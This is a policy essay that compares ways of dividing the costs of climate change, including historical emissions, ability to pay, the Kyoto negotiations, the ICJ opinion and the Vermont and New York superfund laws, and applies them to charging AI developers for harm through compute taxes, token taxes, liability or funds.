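Developed countries could face large costs even without being held responsible for their past emissions. Neumayer cites a 1998 estimate that helping to cut world emissions by 16.5% by 2020 would cost them $119 billion if countries received permits in proportion to past emissions, and $914 billion if they received equal permits per person. Holding them responsible for past emissions would have raised the cost above $914 billion. Some economists concluded that no rich country would sign such a treaty. Neumayer replied that a principle can be right even when it isn't politically feasible.

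It is less clear that equal shares per person are right. Caney points out that nobody can say who has overused the atmosphere without a theory of what each person was entitled to, and asks how earlier generations could have known their quota. He would let the poorest people emit more than others. Other critics ask why the atmosphere should be divided separately from land, oil and other valuable resources. Someone with low emissions and plenty of land may be better off overall than someone with high emissions and little land.

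Another objection is that early emitters acquired a right to keep emitting, much as a squatter can eventually gain title to land. Neumayer answers that even Robert Nozick, a philosopher known for defending strong property rights, allowed people to claim unowned things only if this left nobody else worse off. Emissions that cause dangerous warming do not meet this condition.

The fair-share argument is the hardest to apply to AI because computation has no natural equivalent of the carbon budget. Past carbon emissions had already used part of the atmosphere's capacity before anyone set a limit. Computing time is scarce at any given moment, but an operation performed in 2023 did not use up anything that someone needed in 2026, and revenue from it may even have paid for more chips. A government could create a budget by capping computation, but past operations would use part of it only if the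 government chose to count them.

Even a budget for risk would not give past compute this role, because risk does not rise in proportion to compute. Equal shares per person would also make little sense for developers, which have no populations. Countries with few chips may still have a good claim to a larger share of AI's benefits, but that claim rests on what they lack now and does not depend on how long other countries have had chips.

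### Ability to pay

Shue offers a second principle that applies even if no one has done wrong. When several parties have to contribute to a common effort, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. Shue also argues that they should contribute a larger share of their resources.

In Shue's example, A has an income of $9,000 a year, B has $3,000 and C has $900, and it takes $750 a year to survive where C lives. If everyone pays a third, C is left with $600 and can't survive, while A still has $6,000. The arrangement may sound generous to C because A pays ten times as much. People usually object that higher rates for the rich discourage them from earning more. Shue replies that the best incentives are not necessarily fair.

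Caney combines ability to pay with contribution, in an account with four duties:

- Everyone must keep their emissions within a fair quota.
- Those who exceed it, or have exceeded it since 1990, must compensate others.
- The most advantaged must deal with the harm from emitters who are dead, were excusably ignorant or refuse to pay.
- The most advantaged must also build institutions that discourage people from breaking the rules in future.

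He uses "the most advantaged" to mean rich people, wherever they live, not rich countries. A poor polluter would be excused at first but would have to pay after becoming rich.

Caney uses Peter Singer's example of a child lying face down in a puddle to answer the worry that it is unfair to charge people for damage they did not cause. A passer-by who did not push the child in still has a duty to pull the child out. The example is convincing about rescue, but it is less helpful for deciding who should pay afterward. If the person who pushed the child in is there and can afford to pay, the passer-by can fairly send that person the cleaning bill.

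Caney's account makes the rich pay for all the harm caused by excusably ignorant emitters, which could include the harm from most emissions before 1990. AI developers had early warning and most are still in business, so far less of the cost of AI harm would fall on rich people who had nothing to do with it. Ability to pay would matter mainly when a developer went bankrupt or could not afford to cover all the damage.

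The four grounds can lead to completely different divisions of the same bill. Suppose AI causes $100 million of damage that nobody can trace to one model. Developer P performed 80% of the computation and developer Q performed 20%. Company R sells chips and ran no AI itself. P received 10% of the profits, Q 20% and R 70%. Of the three companies' combined wealth, P has 30%, Q 10% and R 60%. The law had limited each developer to half of all computation, so P exceeded its limit.

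| Ground for payment | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, measured by compute | $80 million | $20 million | $0 |
| Benefit, measured by profit | $10 million | $20 million | $70 million |
| Use beyond the legal limit | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| Ability to pay, at a flat rate on wealth | $30 million | $10 million | $60 million |

A progressive rate would move still more of the last bill to R. Past compute determines the whole division only in the first row. It also affects the division in the third row, but only because the law in this example had already set a limit.

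### Country or developer

Climate negotiators treat countries as the polluters partly for convenience. Caney notes that individuals, companies and international institutions also cause emissions. To justify making states pay, one has to argue either that nobody can measure these other actors' emissions or that states are liable because they permitted them. The second argument still has some force for AI, but the first is weak because a few companies perform much of the computation, and estimating one company's use is often easier than deciding which country to attribute it to.

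Suppose an American company trains a model on an Emirati company's chips in a Malaysian data center and sells the model mainly to customers in Germany. All four countries are connected to the same operations, but in morally different ways.

As the host, Malaysia supplied the data center with land and electricity and may have collected taxes. A landlord isn't normally responsible for a tenant's fraud, but becomes partly responsible if they know about it and keep taking the rent. Malaysia's position would be similar. It would bear much more responsibility if it had attracted the data center by promising not to ask what ran there.

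A private Emirati company is separate from the Emirati state. If the state owned the company, it would share responsibility because it rented out powerful equipment when it could have refused, but it still wouldn't have chosen what to train or how to release it.

The United States could have required the developer to test its model. In the 2023 book that Caney discusses, Gosseries allows that people can be liable for the acts of those they have a duty to supervise, as parents are for young children. A government that ignored good evidence of danger would be responsible on similar grounds, but its responsibility would depend on what it knew and could have done, not on the number of operations. It might owe a great deal for ignoring a dangerous run of 10²⁵ FLOP and nothing for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP that it supervised carefully.

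German customers paid for the model and benefited from using it, so they bear some responsibility for harms they could have foreseen from their own use. But a hospital that used it to read X-rays did not help a criminal who used it to steal passwords.

A country's connections to an AI developer don't make the whole country responsible for everything the developer does. Caney thinks it implausible to make all citizens pay when particular people choose to take long-haul flights or particular firms choose to extract more oil. An American nurse has even less to do with a laboratory's decision to train a model. It makes more sense to hold the developer responsible for its own conduct and the state for its own failures.

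A developer's home state has a reason to guarantee compensation in case the company can't pay, even if the state did nothing wrong. States have far more money than any developer, and one government can press another for compensation when foreign victims have no practical way to sue. But the state's citizens could fairly complain if the company had kept the profits and left them with the losses.

Charging states and developers separately for the same compute would count it twice. Suppose an American developer performed 60% of the relevant computation and a Chinese developer 40%, and the damage was $100 million. Charging the developers in proportion to their compute would raise the full $100 million. Charging the United States and China on the same basis would raise another $100 million, bringing the total to twice the damage. Charging the host countries, chip owners and users as well would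 raise the total further.

Two people who push a car off a cliff may each be fully to blame, but the owner has lost only one car. Halving every charge would correct the total, but taxpayers would then pay half of the companies' bill, which would need its own justification. It would be better to bill the developers first and charge states only for what the developers can't pay. If the American developer had only $45 million to pay a $60 million bill, the United States would pay the remaining $15 million and could try to recover it later. With the Chinese developer's $40 million, the total would be $100 million.

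A state that hid evidence of the danger could owe an additional penalty for doing so, but counting the developer's operations a second time would not be a valid way to set the amount.

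## How treaties, courts and statutes have used past emissions

No climate treaty sets a country's emissions target or its payments by its share of cumulative emissions. Brazil proposed such a rule for targets in 1997, but other governments did not adopt it. The US states of Vermont and New York have the clearest formulas for calculating charges from past emissions, which they apply to fossil fuel companies rather than countries.

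### Brazil's formula

In 1997 governments were negotiating the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty to give developed countries binding limits on emissions. Brazil proposed that these countries together cut their emissions to 30% below the 1990 level by 2020, and that they divide the cut according to the warming each had caused:

country's cut = group's cut × (warming the country caused / warming the group caused)

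For example, if country A has emitted 24 units in total and country B has emitted 16, and warming is proportional to those totals, A caused 60% of their combined warming. In the latest year A emitted 6 units and B emitted 9, so a 30% cut in their combined emissions is 4.5 units. If that cut is divided by share of warming, A would have to cut 2.7 units, or 45% of its annual emissions, and B would have to cut 1.8, or 20%.

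The negotiators instead bargained over percentage cuts from each country's 1990 emissions, and settled on 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan. Past emissions therefore affected the Kyoto targets in the opposite direction from Brazil's proposal. The more a country had emitted in 1990, the more it could go on emitting, which is a form of grandfathering.

Brazil's method for estimating warming also had a technical flaw. It assumed that the carbon dioxide from each emission decays over time, and that temperature rises in proportion to the extra concentration added up over the years. This leaves out the heat that a warmer planet loses to space. If L is the gas's lifetime in the atmosphere and a is the age of the emission, the method gives each tonne a weight of

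weight = L × (1 − e^(−a/L))

With a 140-year lifetime, the model counts a tonne emitted a century ago nearly four times as much as one emitted 20 years ago, although the two have caused about the same warming. This bias penalizes countries that industrialized early, which fits Enting's finding that the model exaggerated Britain's contribution.

The Kyoto conference sent the proposal to the climate convention's scientific advisory body. The model needed work, but the referral also let developed countries avoid accepting or rejecting the principle. Researchers studied the method until 2008. In a 2011 paper that grew out of this work, Niklas Höhne and colleagues found that moving the start date between 1750 and 1990 changed countries' shares by a factor of about 1.3 on average and 2.2 at most. Including or excluding land use, or gases other than carbon dioxide, changed the shares of a third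 of countries by a factor of at least five. The choice of climate model mattered less than gaps in old emissions data.

The proposal remained stalled even as the science improved. In 2013 Brazil asked governments to have the IPCC develop a standard method for calculating historical responsibility, but developed countries blocked the request.

### Differentiation without a formula

The 1992 climate convention had already established a looser principle. Its members agreed to protect the climate in line with their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", with developed countries taking the lead. "Responsibilities" can mean what a country has done or what it ought to do, and "capabilities" adds ability to pay, so governments that disagreed about historical responsibility could accept the same wording. In the convention's preamble, members acknowledged that developed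 countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions. But when governments adopted a similar principle that year in the Rio Declaration, a broader statement on environment and development, the United States formally rejected any reading that implied legal liability.

The negotiators applied the principle by listing countries in Annex I, without calculating any country's share. The list consisted roughly of the countries that then belonged to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, together with Russia and other formerly communist countries in Europe. It includes Luxembourg but not China, whose cumulative emissions were already far larger. South Korea has since become rich and joined the OECD but is still not in Annex I.

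In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments kept the principle, adding the words "in the light of different national circumstances", but stopped using the lists. Each country now chooses its own target. Developed countries must provide finance to developing ones, but the agreement doesn't set each donor's share. Developed countries "should" also lead by cutting emissions across their whole economies. A late draft used "shall", which would have made this a binding duty, but the United States insisted on "should".

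The Paris Agreement also has an article on loss and damage, the harm from climate change that countries fail to prevent or adapt to. When governments adopted the agreement, they stated in a separate decision that this article "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The exclusion covers only this article and does not affect the rest of international law. When they joined the agreement, several Pacific island states declared that they were not giving up any right to bring claims.

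### Contributions to the loss and damage fund

Governments agreed in 2022 to create the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage and set its rules a year later. Contributions are voluntary. In the rules, governments urged developed countries to keep providing support and encouraged others to do so, but they set no scale of payments and did not mention any country's share of past emissions.

By the middle of 2025, pledges to the fund came to about $768 million. The United States had pledged $17.5 million, or 2.3%, and then gave up its seat on the fund's board. It has produced roughly a fifth of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, and a fifth of the total pledged would have been over $150 million. The United Arab Emirates, which was hosting the annual climate conference when it made its pledge, promised $100 million, or 13%, although it has produced well under 1% of historical emissions. The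 fund has no scale for setting contributions, and the Loss and Damage Collaboration's calculation of a fair American contribution is a proposal for one.

Governments accept formulas for sharing costs in other settings. The United Nations divides its regular budget by a scale based mainly on national income, with a maximum of 22% for any one country. The scale reflects ability to pay, and countries can contribute without admitting that they caused a problem.

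### What courts have said about countries and companies

The United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, what international law requires of states on climate change and what follows if they fail to comply. The court answered in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion. Such opinions are not binding, but lawyers and other courts treat them as authoritative.

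The judges concluded that "it is scientifically possible to determine each State's total contribution to global emissions", counting both historical and current emissions, according to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. They thereby rejected some governments' argument that nobody could separate one country's contribution from everyone else's. They also held that a single state can be responsible even though climate change results from the acts of many.

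Under the opinion, countries can be legally accountable for breaking their obligations, though Carbon Brief's *ICJ* (2025) summarizes this more loosely as accountability for their greenhouse gas emissions. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, quotes the Court's statement that the wrongful act is "not the emission of greenhouse gases per se" but the breach of a duty, such as a failure to regulate private companies. A state with an enormous historical total could therefore owe nothing if it had broken no duty, while a state with a small total might owe compensation because it had issued drilling licenses carelessly.

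This greatly limits the use of totals that go back to 1850. A state can generally breach only an obligation that bound it at the time, and states had no climate treaty before 1992. The claimant must also show that the breach caused the damage, and the judges accepted that this link is "more tenuous" for climate change than for local pollution, though not impossible to prove. Attribution research can help prove this link, but it can't establish that the state breached an obligation.

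The International Court of Justice said that the standard for judging a country's target under the Paris Agreement varies with the country's past emissions, level of development and circumstances. A large past emitter therefore has to do more, but the judges gave no numbers or weights for these factors. They also found that the climate treaties do not replace the ordinary rules on state responsibility, so the Paris exclusion doesn't prevent a claim under those rules.

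Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, asked German courts to make the energy company RWE pay 0.47% of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, or about €17,000, because that was RWE's share of historical industrial emissions in the Carbon Majors data. In May 2025 a court in Hamm accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable in proportion to its emissions, but dismissed the case because the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years was only about 1%.

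### The Vermont and New York climate superfund laws

In 2024 Vermont and then New York passed laws that make companies pay for adapting to climate change. Both laws take their name and approach from the federal Superfund law of 1980, which makes companies pay to clean up toxic waste sites even where the dumping was legal at the time.

| | Vermont | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Years counted | 1995–2024 | 2000–2024 |
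| Companies covered | Fossil fuel producers and refiners responsible for more than 1 billion tonnes | The same |
| Sum sought | The state's costs, not yet calculated | $75 billion over 25 years |
| Fault needed | No | No |
| Position in late 2026 | Lawsuits pending | Blocked by two federal judges, with the state appealing |

Only large companies reach New York's threshold. Burning a barrel of crude oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an oil company would have to produce about 255,000 barrels a day for 25 years to reach it. Emissions count toward the threshold wherever in the world they occurred, but the company must have enough connection with New York for the state's courts to have power over it.

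The starting years, 1995 and 2000, come after the IPCC's first report, so it is hard for a company to plead ignorance. They also leave out about half of the fossil carbon dioxide ever emitted, which favors old companies such as Chevron.

New York's formula, in the amended text that FindLaw reproduces, charges only for emissions above the threshold. If E is a company's covered emissions in billions of tonnes, then

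company's bill = sum sought × (E − 1) / (total of E − 1 for all responsible parties)

New York's law as first enacted, published by the New York State Senate, includes $75 billion in its formula. Vermont's law has no such figure. Counsel Stack's *State Treasurer report on the cost to Vermont* (2026) reproduces the section that gives the state treasurer until January 15, 2027 to report what covered emissions have cost the state.

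Vermont's law also divides the costs in proportion to emissions, but it is less clear about which emissions make up the total. New York's text refers to the shares "of all responsible parties", so the companies billed always pay the full sum between them. Vermont's refers only to the "aggregate applicable shares" of covered emissions. A company could argue that the total includes smaller producers' emissions, which would reduce the bill for every company charged.

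Vermont treats companies under common control as one and makes each liable for everything the group owes. Without this rule, a company responsible for 3 billion tonnes could avoid liability by splitting into four subsidiaries.

### Chevron's bill under the New York formula

New York's regulators had only begun to work out who owed what when the courts stopped them, so any calculation needs assumptions. The world emitted roughly 830 billion tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide from 2000 through 2024. If Chevron's products accounted for 1.3% throughout, as they did in 2024, its covered emissions are about 11 billion tonnes, or 10 billion above the threshold. Suppose that there are 40 responsible parties and that they account for 190 billion tonnes between them. Subtracting a billion for each leaves 150 billion. Then

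Chevron's bill = $75 billion × 10 / 150 = $5 billion

That is $200 million a year for 25 years, or 50 cents for each tonne above the threshold.

Without the subtraction, Chevron would owe 11/190 of the total, or about $4.3 billion. The subtraction moves costs from smaller companies to larger ones. A company with 1.2 billion tonnes would owe $100 million instead of about $474 million. One just above the threshold would owe almost nothing, so no company faces a large bill for barely crossing it.

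Chevron pays 6.7% of the sum in this example although it caused only 1.3% of the period's emissions, because smaller producers and companies beyond the state's reach pay nothing. Its payment looks less unfair when compared with the total expected damage, of which the $75 billion is only a part. The law's sponsors estimate that extreme weather will cost New York more than half a trillion dollars by 2050 (quoted in Green Energy Times, *New York joins Vermont with climate change superfund bill*, 2025). Chevron's $5 billion would be at most 1% of that, which is less than its share of emissions.

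The amount a company owes also depends on which other companies the state can charge. The sponsors estimated a charge of $644 million for Saudi Aramco. This must be an annual amount, since over 25 years it comes to $16.1 billion, or about 21% of the total. If foreign companies accounted for half of the 150 billion tonnes and New York could not charge them, the formula would double Chevron's charge to $10 billion, even though Chevron had produced nothing more.

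### The challenges in court

Opponents of the two laws argue mainly that federal law pre-empts them, meaning it overrides state law on the same subject. Twenty-two states led by West Virginia sued New York in February 2025, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups. According to *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes*, President Trump told the Attorney General in April 2025 to act against such laws, and the federal government sued both Vermont and New York the following month. In its complaints, the federal government also argues that the laws regulate conduct outside the states' borders and interfere with interstate commerce.

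New York lost in court twice within a month. *Federal Court Blocks New York's $75 Billion Climate Superfund Act* (Leopold, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes the first ruling, which Judge Brenda Sannes issued on August 31, 2026. She relied on a 2021 decision in which a federal appeals court rejected New York City's claim for damages from oil companies. The appeals court reasoned that making companies pay for worldwide emissions amounts to regulating those emissions (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*). Sannes found "very little daylight" between the city's claim and the state's new law. She concluded that the Clean Air Act, the federal law on air pollution, left New York no power to impose such a charge. She also held that billing foreign producers would intrude on foreign affairs, which the Constitution leaves mostly to the federal government.

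On September 23 a second judge, Kevin Castel, ruled for the federal government and permanently barred New York from enforcing the law, according to the law blog Gravel2Gavel. *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings with $75 billion funding plan* (2026) reports that the state has appealed.

New York says it is raising money for flood defenses and other local needs, not regulating pollution. The timing of the charge supports this argument, because a bill for emissions up to 2024 can't reduce those emissions. But a company that expects states to send more such bills has a reason to produce less now, and the laws resemble regulation more as this deterrent gets stronger.

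In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the basis for its climate rules. Sannes held that the withdrawal did not change the result, because Congress had given the subject to the agency whether or not the agency acts. At the Supreme Court in October, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether this would mean that "nobody can sue at all."

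The case before the Supreme Court is *Suncor Energy v. Boulder County*. Boulder, in Colorado, wants Suncor and ExxonMobil to pay for wildfire damage that it says climate change made worse, and accuses them of playing down risks that their own research had shown. This is an ordinary damages claim and involves no formula, but the companies' defense is the same as in New York. Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026) reports that most of the justices seemed doubtful of Boulder's position. A decision is likely by the end of June 2027. Pat Parenteau, a retired law professor, told Winters (*States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm*, 2026) that a ruling could, at worst, end every state-level claim of this kind.

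Vermont's law was still in force in the autumn of 2026. Judge Mary Kay Lanthier heard arguments in March, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and the challenges were still pending when Leopold and colleagues wrote in September. Vermont is in the same federal appeals circuit as New York, so the 2021 decision binds Lanthier too. Lawmakers from Connecticut, Hawaii, Rhode Island, New Jersey and New Hampshire told Winters that the New York rulings had limited relevance to their states. That is reasonable for four of them, but Connecticut is in the same circuit as New York and Vermont.

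Both New York judges ruled that a state may not bill companies for their share of past emissions, but neither decided whether that share is a fair basis for a bill. Congress could adopt the same formula without a pre-emption problem, although companies could still object on constitutional grounds to paying for conduct that was lawful at the time.

Historical totals have had much more influence on arguments about climate change than on legal obligations, partly because a treaty binds only the countries that agree to it. Those with the largest historical totals have refused to accept a formula that would charge them for the past. A state legislature doesn't need the consent of the companies it bills, so New York could enact a formula that no climate conference has accepted. But the judges objected to its attempt to charge companies for emissions all over the world.

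## Dividing the costs of AI harm by past or present compute

New York's climate law charges fossil fuel companies by the tonne of emissions. A state that wanted to recover the costs of AI harm similarly would first have to decide what to count. Frazier, who proposed an AI superfund in October 2024, gives two examples that would need different measures. In one, cyberattacks increase over five years and investigators trace a meaningful fraction of them to advances in AI, so the developers of the models involved pay part of the public cost of recovery. In the other, economists estimate how much unemployment AI has caused, and the companies that contributed most to it by adopting AI help pay to support the affected workers and towns, whether or not those companies have trained a model.

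A legislature could copy New York's approach and replace tonnes with operations:

company's bill = sum sought × company's operations / operations of all covered companies

Dividing the costs by compute would suit neither example. A developer whose models refused to help attackers would pay as much per operation as one whose models helped them, and an employer that replaced its staff with a rented model might pay nothing. Frazier calls a fair and accurate division of the costs a "big if".

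### Taxes on tokens, computation and electricity

Most other proposals would charge for current activity. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) calls for research on a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. At 10%, a provider that bills a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would apply only to use by final customers, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. The money would go to the country where the customer is, so a country with no AI developers or data centers could still collect it.

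The investor Mark Cuban and the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow have proposed a tax per token instead. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) objects that the number of tokens measures the wrong thing and that a provider can redefine a token. If a company changed its software so that each token covered twice as much text, it would halve its tax without changing its service. A tax set as a percentage of the customer's bill avoids this problem.

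The tax has a simple rate but would be hard to enforce. Irwin and colleagues would have the cloud company that hosts a model check the provider's reported tokens against its own logs. If that failed, the provider would pay a standard amount based on average use of similar models. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generates its answers. Researchers have not yet worked out how to make the first two methods work, so a government that adopted the tax today would have to rely on audits, which companies would resist to protect their trade secrets.

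A tax on operations would be easier to audit, but Irwin and colleagues think it would track economic value less well. Suppose a model writes the code for a website, and the model's developer then halves the operations this takes. The website is worth the same and replaces the same amount of human work, yet the tax falls by half. This is a good objection if the tax is meant to replace lost income tax from workers, but not if it is meant to pay for the burden that data centers put on the electricity grid, because the developer has reduced that burden.

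A fixed tax per operation would also rise relative to the price of computation as computation got cheaper. If the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, a tax that starts at 10% of the price will reach 73% after five years. Taxing a percentage of the price would avoid this, but a company that runs its own chips doesn't buy its computation from anyone, so there is no price to tax.

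*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys these taxes and several others that politicians have taken up. Virginia lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair, financed by technology companies. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their equity, to start a public investment fund. The Sanders bill comes closest to taxing past activity, since a company's value partly reflects what it has already built, but investors' expectations about the future can raise that value just as much.

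The choice also affects how long the revenue lasts. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* models an economy in which AI can do all essential work. Hardware then becomes the scarce resource, and the share of income that goes to AI services shrinks toward zero. The paper concludes that a token tax could reduce inequality at first but would eventually become irrelevant, whereas a tax on capital, including chips and robots, would keep its base.

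### Who bears the cost, and what escapes

The company that pays a tax may not be the one that bears its cost. Economists call the final distribution of that cost the tax's incidence. Faivre and Cen write that a company could respond to a tax on AI electricity use by designing models that give shorter answers, switching to more efficient methods, or raising its prices. Higher prices can still serve the tax's purpose if they reduce harmful use, but passing the cost to customers defeats a tax meant to make developers compensate victims.

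Unlike charges for present compute, charges for past compute fall mostly on a company's owners. A bill for operations performed in 2023 doesn't change the cost of answering the next question, so a company that already charges its most profitable price has no reason to raise it.

It also matters whether a government bills the owners of chips or developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of the chips they use. If owners paid a tax on current use, cloud companies could pass much of the tax on to developers by raising rents. They would find it much harder to pass on a charge for past use, because their customers have already paid for that computing time under contracts that did not mention the charge.

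Companies can also move or reorganize to avoid a tax, which economists call leakage. A tax on data centers gives them a reason to compute in another state or country. If the tax applies only to computation that companies buy, large firms can avoid it by building their own data centers. A token tax misses most upstream training. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that a company could also avoid it by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, objects that a domestic AI tax would make untaxed foreign models more attractive and would require surveillance to enforce. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* argues that a country such as the United Kingdom, which mostly buys AI from abroad, could tax the value domestically, wherever the servers are. This would address the use of foreign servers, but not the use of private ones to avoid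 the tax.

Past compute can't leak in this way, because nobody can move an operation that has already happened. But it is much harder to measure, since a government can require companies to meter only their future operations. Any tax on AI compute also needs a definition of AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether the electricity used to produce a page of search results should count if those results later become training data. Under a current tax, a company can ask the authorities what counts and keep records accordingly, whereas a historical charge would require officials to sort old workloads that nobody had labelled.

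### Dividing $10 billion between countries

Suppose governments agree to create a $10 billion fund for AI harm. The table shows what the United States and China would each pay under different ways of dividing the cost.

| Basis for division | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI compute since 2022, by location | $7.2 billion | about $1 billion |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by owner | at least $7.1 billion | just over $0.5 billion |
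| New AI compute in the first half of 2026, by location | $7.8 billion | at most $2.2 billion |
| AI revenue of eight leading developers | $9.1 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Fossil carbon dioxide since 1850 | $2.4 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Fossil carbon dioxide in the latest year | $1.3 billion | $3.2 billion |

The compute rows count chips acquired or owned, because no one has published national totals of operations performed. The figure for new compute uses the 78% American share that 何 reported. China's share is less clear, but it can't exceed the remaining 22%. The revenue row uses Epoch AI's estimate that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, which gives those two companies about 100/110 of the combined revenue. Adding Google and other large American companies would probably raise the American share.

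China's bill under the ownership rule is very uncertain. It could nearly triple, to about $1.4 billion, depending on how smuggled chips and chips rented abroad are counted. That would not change the order, since Epoch AI considers it unlikely that China has smuggled in the millions of chips it would need to close much of the gap with the largest American owners.

Switching from cumulative to annual emissions doubles China's payment and cuts America's by almost half, so China pays more than the United States. Switching from cumulative to new compute adds $0.6 billion to the American payment, which remains far larger than China's. The United States has the most AI compute and is also acquiring the most, but it now emits much less than China despite having the largest total of past emissions.

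Choosing between past and present compute could change whether the United States or China bears the larger share of the costs of AI harm in future, but only briefly while compute grows quickly. If cumulative compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales, and China added 50% of each year's new compute while the United States added 40%, China would overtake the United States on the cumulative measure in the third year. Counting only fossil carbon dioxide, China would need about 20 years to overtake the United States on cumulative emissions if both countries' annual emissions stayed constant.

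The United States would pay three times as much under cumulative compute as under cumulative emissions, so it would probably oppose the compute rule. It has fought smaller charges. Irwin and colleagues note that it threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, most of which came from American companies. They suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its AI Act.

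### Surprise charges and announced charges

A surprise bill for past compute cannot change what a company has already done. Faivre and Cen state that a tax meant to correct behavior should apply to something the payer can still reduce. A surprise charge could still raise money, and it wouldn't discourage future training runs if companies believed it would never happen again. But once a government had billed them for compute used in 2023, they would probably expect a bill for 2027 and might train less or move their assets out of the government's reach.

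If a government announces today that it will charge for today's operations later, the rule acts like a tax on current use. A company would compare the value of each operation with

cost today = chance of paying × later charge / (1 + r)^T

where T is the number of years until payment and r is the annual rate at which the company discounts future costs. Suppose the charge is $1 for each hour of use of an H100 chip, due in five years. A company that discounts at 10% and thinks it has a 50% chance of having to pay will treat the charge as a tax of about 31 cents an hour. A company that expects to be bankrupt by then will ignore it.

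The deterrent is much weaker if the government fixes the total sum instead of the charge per operation. If the world's cumulative compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 98 times as large in five years. The charge for an operation performed today would then be about 1% of what it would be if the government divided the same sum now. With fivefold annual growth, it would be about 0.03%.

Dividing a fixed sum also weakens the deterrent most for the largest companies. An extra operation increases a company's own share but slightly reduces the charge on every operation it has already performed. The net effect is

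cost of one more operation = (fund / total operations) × (1 − company's share)

If a fixed sum is divided in proportion to either cumulative or current compute, a company with 60% of the total would pay only 40% of the average charge for each additional operation, while a tiny company would pay almost the full average. A constant rate per operation would give both companies the same incentive.

### A company that stops and one that starts late

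In a hypothetical case, three companies train AI over four years. The first uses 1, 5 and 25 units of compute in years 1 to 3 and then stops training. The second does the same but uses another 125 units in year 4. The third does nothing until year 4, when it uses 125 units in a single training run. At the end of that year, AI harm costing $10 billion appears.

| Rule | Company that stops | Company that continues | Company that starts late |
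|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative compute | $1 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| Cumulative compute, if annual totals had been flat | $3.75 billion | $5 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Compute in year 4 | $0 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Proven causation, if the company that stopped made the harmful model | $10 billion | $0 | $0 |

In the second row, each company uses 10 units of compute in every year it is active. The company that stops pays far more in this case, because its past compute is a larger share of the total when yearly compute does not grow.

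Suppose the company stopped because it decided that training was too dangerous. A charge for cumulative compute would encourage that decision only if it were announced in advance, so that the company knew that continuing with 125 units in year 4 would raise its bill from $1 billion to almost $3.6 billion. A charge based on year 4 alone would reward stopping even more, but it would equally reward a company that released a dangerous model and left before anyone noticed the damage.

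Under the compute rules, the late company pays $4 billion or $5 billion even if it has not released its model and had no part in the harm. If the charge were imposed without warning, the company would learn of it only after finishing its run. If it knew the rule in advance, it could do a smaller run or wait. If the charge applied only to the year when harm appeared, it would have a strong reason to postpone the run after the first reports of harm. Under a rule that required proof of causation, it would owe nothing until its own model caused harm.

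A fund that collected money each year would avoid much of this gaming, because a company that stopped would already have paid for its earlier compute. At about $32 million per unit, the company that stopped would have paid $1 billion by the end of year 3, and the other two would have paid $5 billion and $4 billion by the end of year 4. These are the same amounts as under division by cumulative compute, because a constant tax on each year's operations adds up to a tax on the cumulative total.

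The dispute over whether to charge for past or current compute would then concern only operations performed before the tax began. At fivefold annual growth, these would make up 20% of the cumulative total after a year of the tax and 4% after two. The main drawback of collecting in advance is that nobody knows how much harm there will be, so the fund might collect far too much or too little.

### Liability for proven harm

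Under any of the compute charges, two companies that use equal compute pay the same amount, even if one tests its model thoroughly and the other releases it untested. Liability for proven harm rewards care, because a careful company can expect fewer claims. Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for models that do well on safety tests, but warn that companies may learn to pass the tests without making their models much safer.

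Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues that American law gives AI developers too little reason to be careful. A victim generally has to prove negligence, which means showing that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. If a company does all the standard safety tests and a criminal still tricks its model into running a huge internet scam, the company will probably not be liable. Weil would make developers of advanced AI strictly liable, as the law already does for people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Developers would then pay for foreseeable harm even if they had taken every usual precaution.

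Strict liability doesn't deter harm that costs more than a company can pay. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a small accident shows that a much worse one was possible. If insurers will cover at most $10 billion, and there are ten such near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can account for catastrophes costing up to $100 billion. With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $10 trillion. The method fails if the catastrophe comes with little warning.

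A shared fund can pay victims when the responsible company can't. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits liability for American nuclear accidents. If damage exceeds the insurance of the plant involved, the operators of other reactors must contribute, up to a limit for each reactor. They pay according to the reactors they are licensed to run at the time, regardless of how much electricity those reactors have produced. An AI fund could likewise charge current developers. However, Weil argues that a cap on liability weakens the incentive to prevent catastrophes, so it makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims.

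### Harm that nobody can trace

Lawsuits also fail when no one can identify who caused a harm. Weil gives the spread of misinformation as an example, since no one would have a right to sue over it. Dividing the costs in proportion to activity is easiest to defend in such cases.

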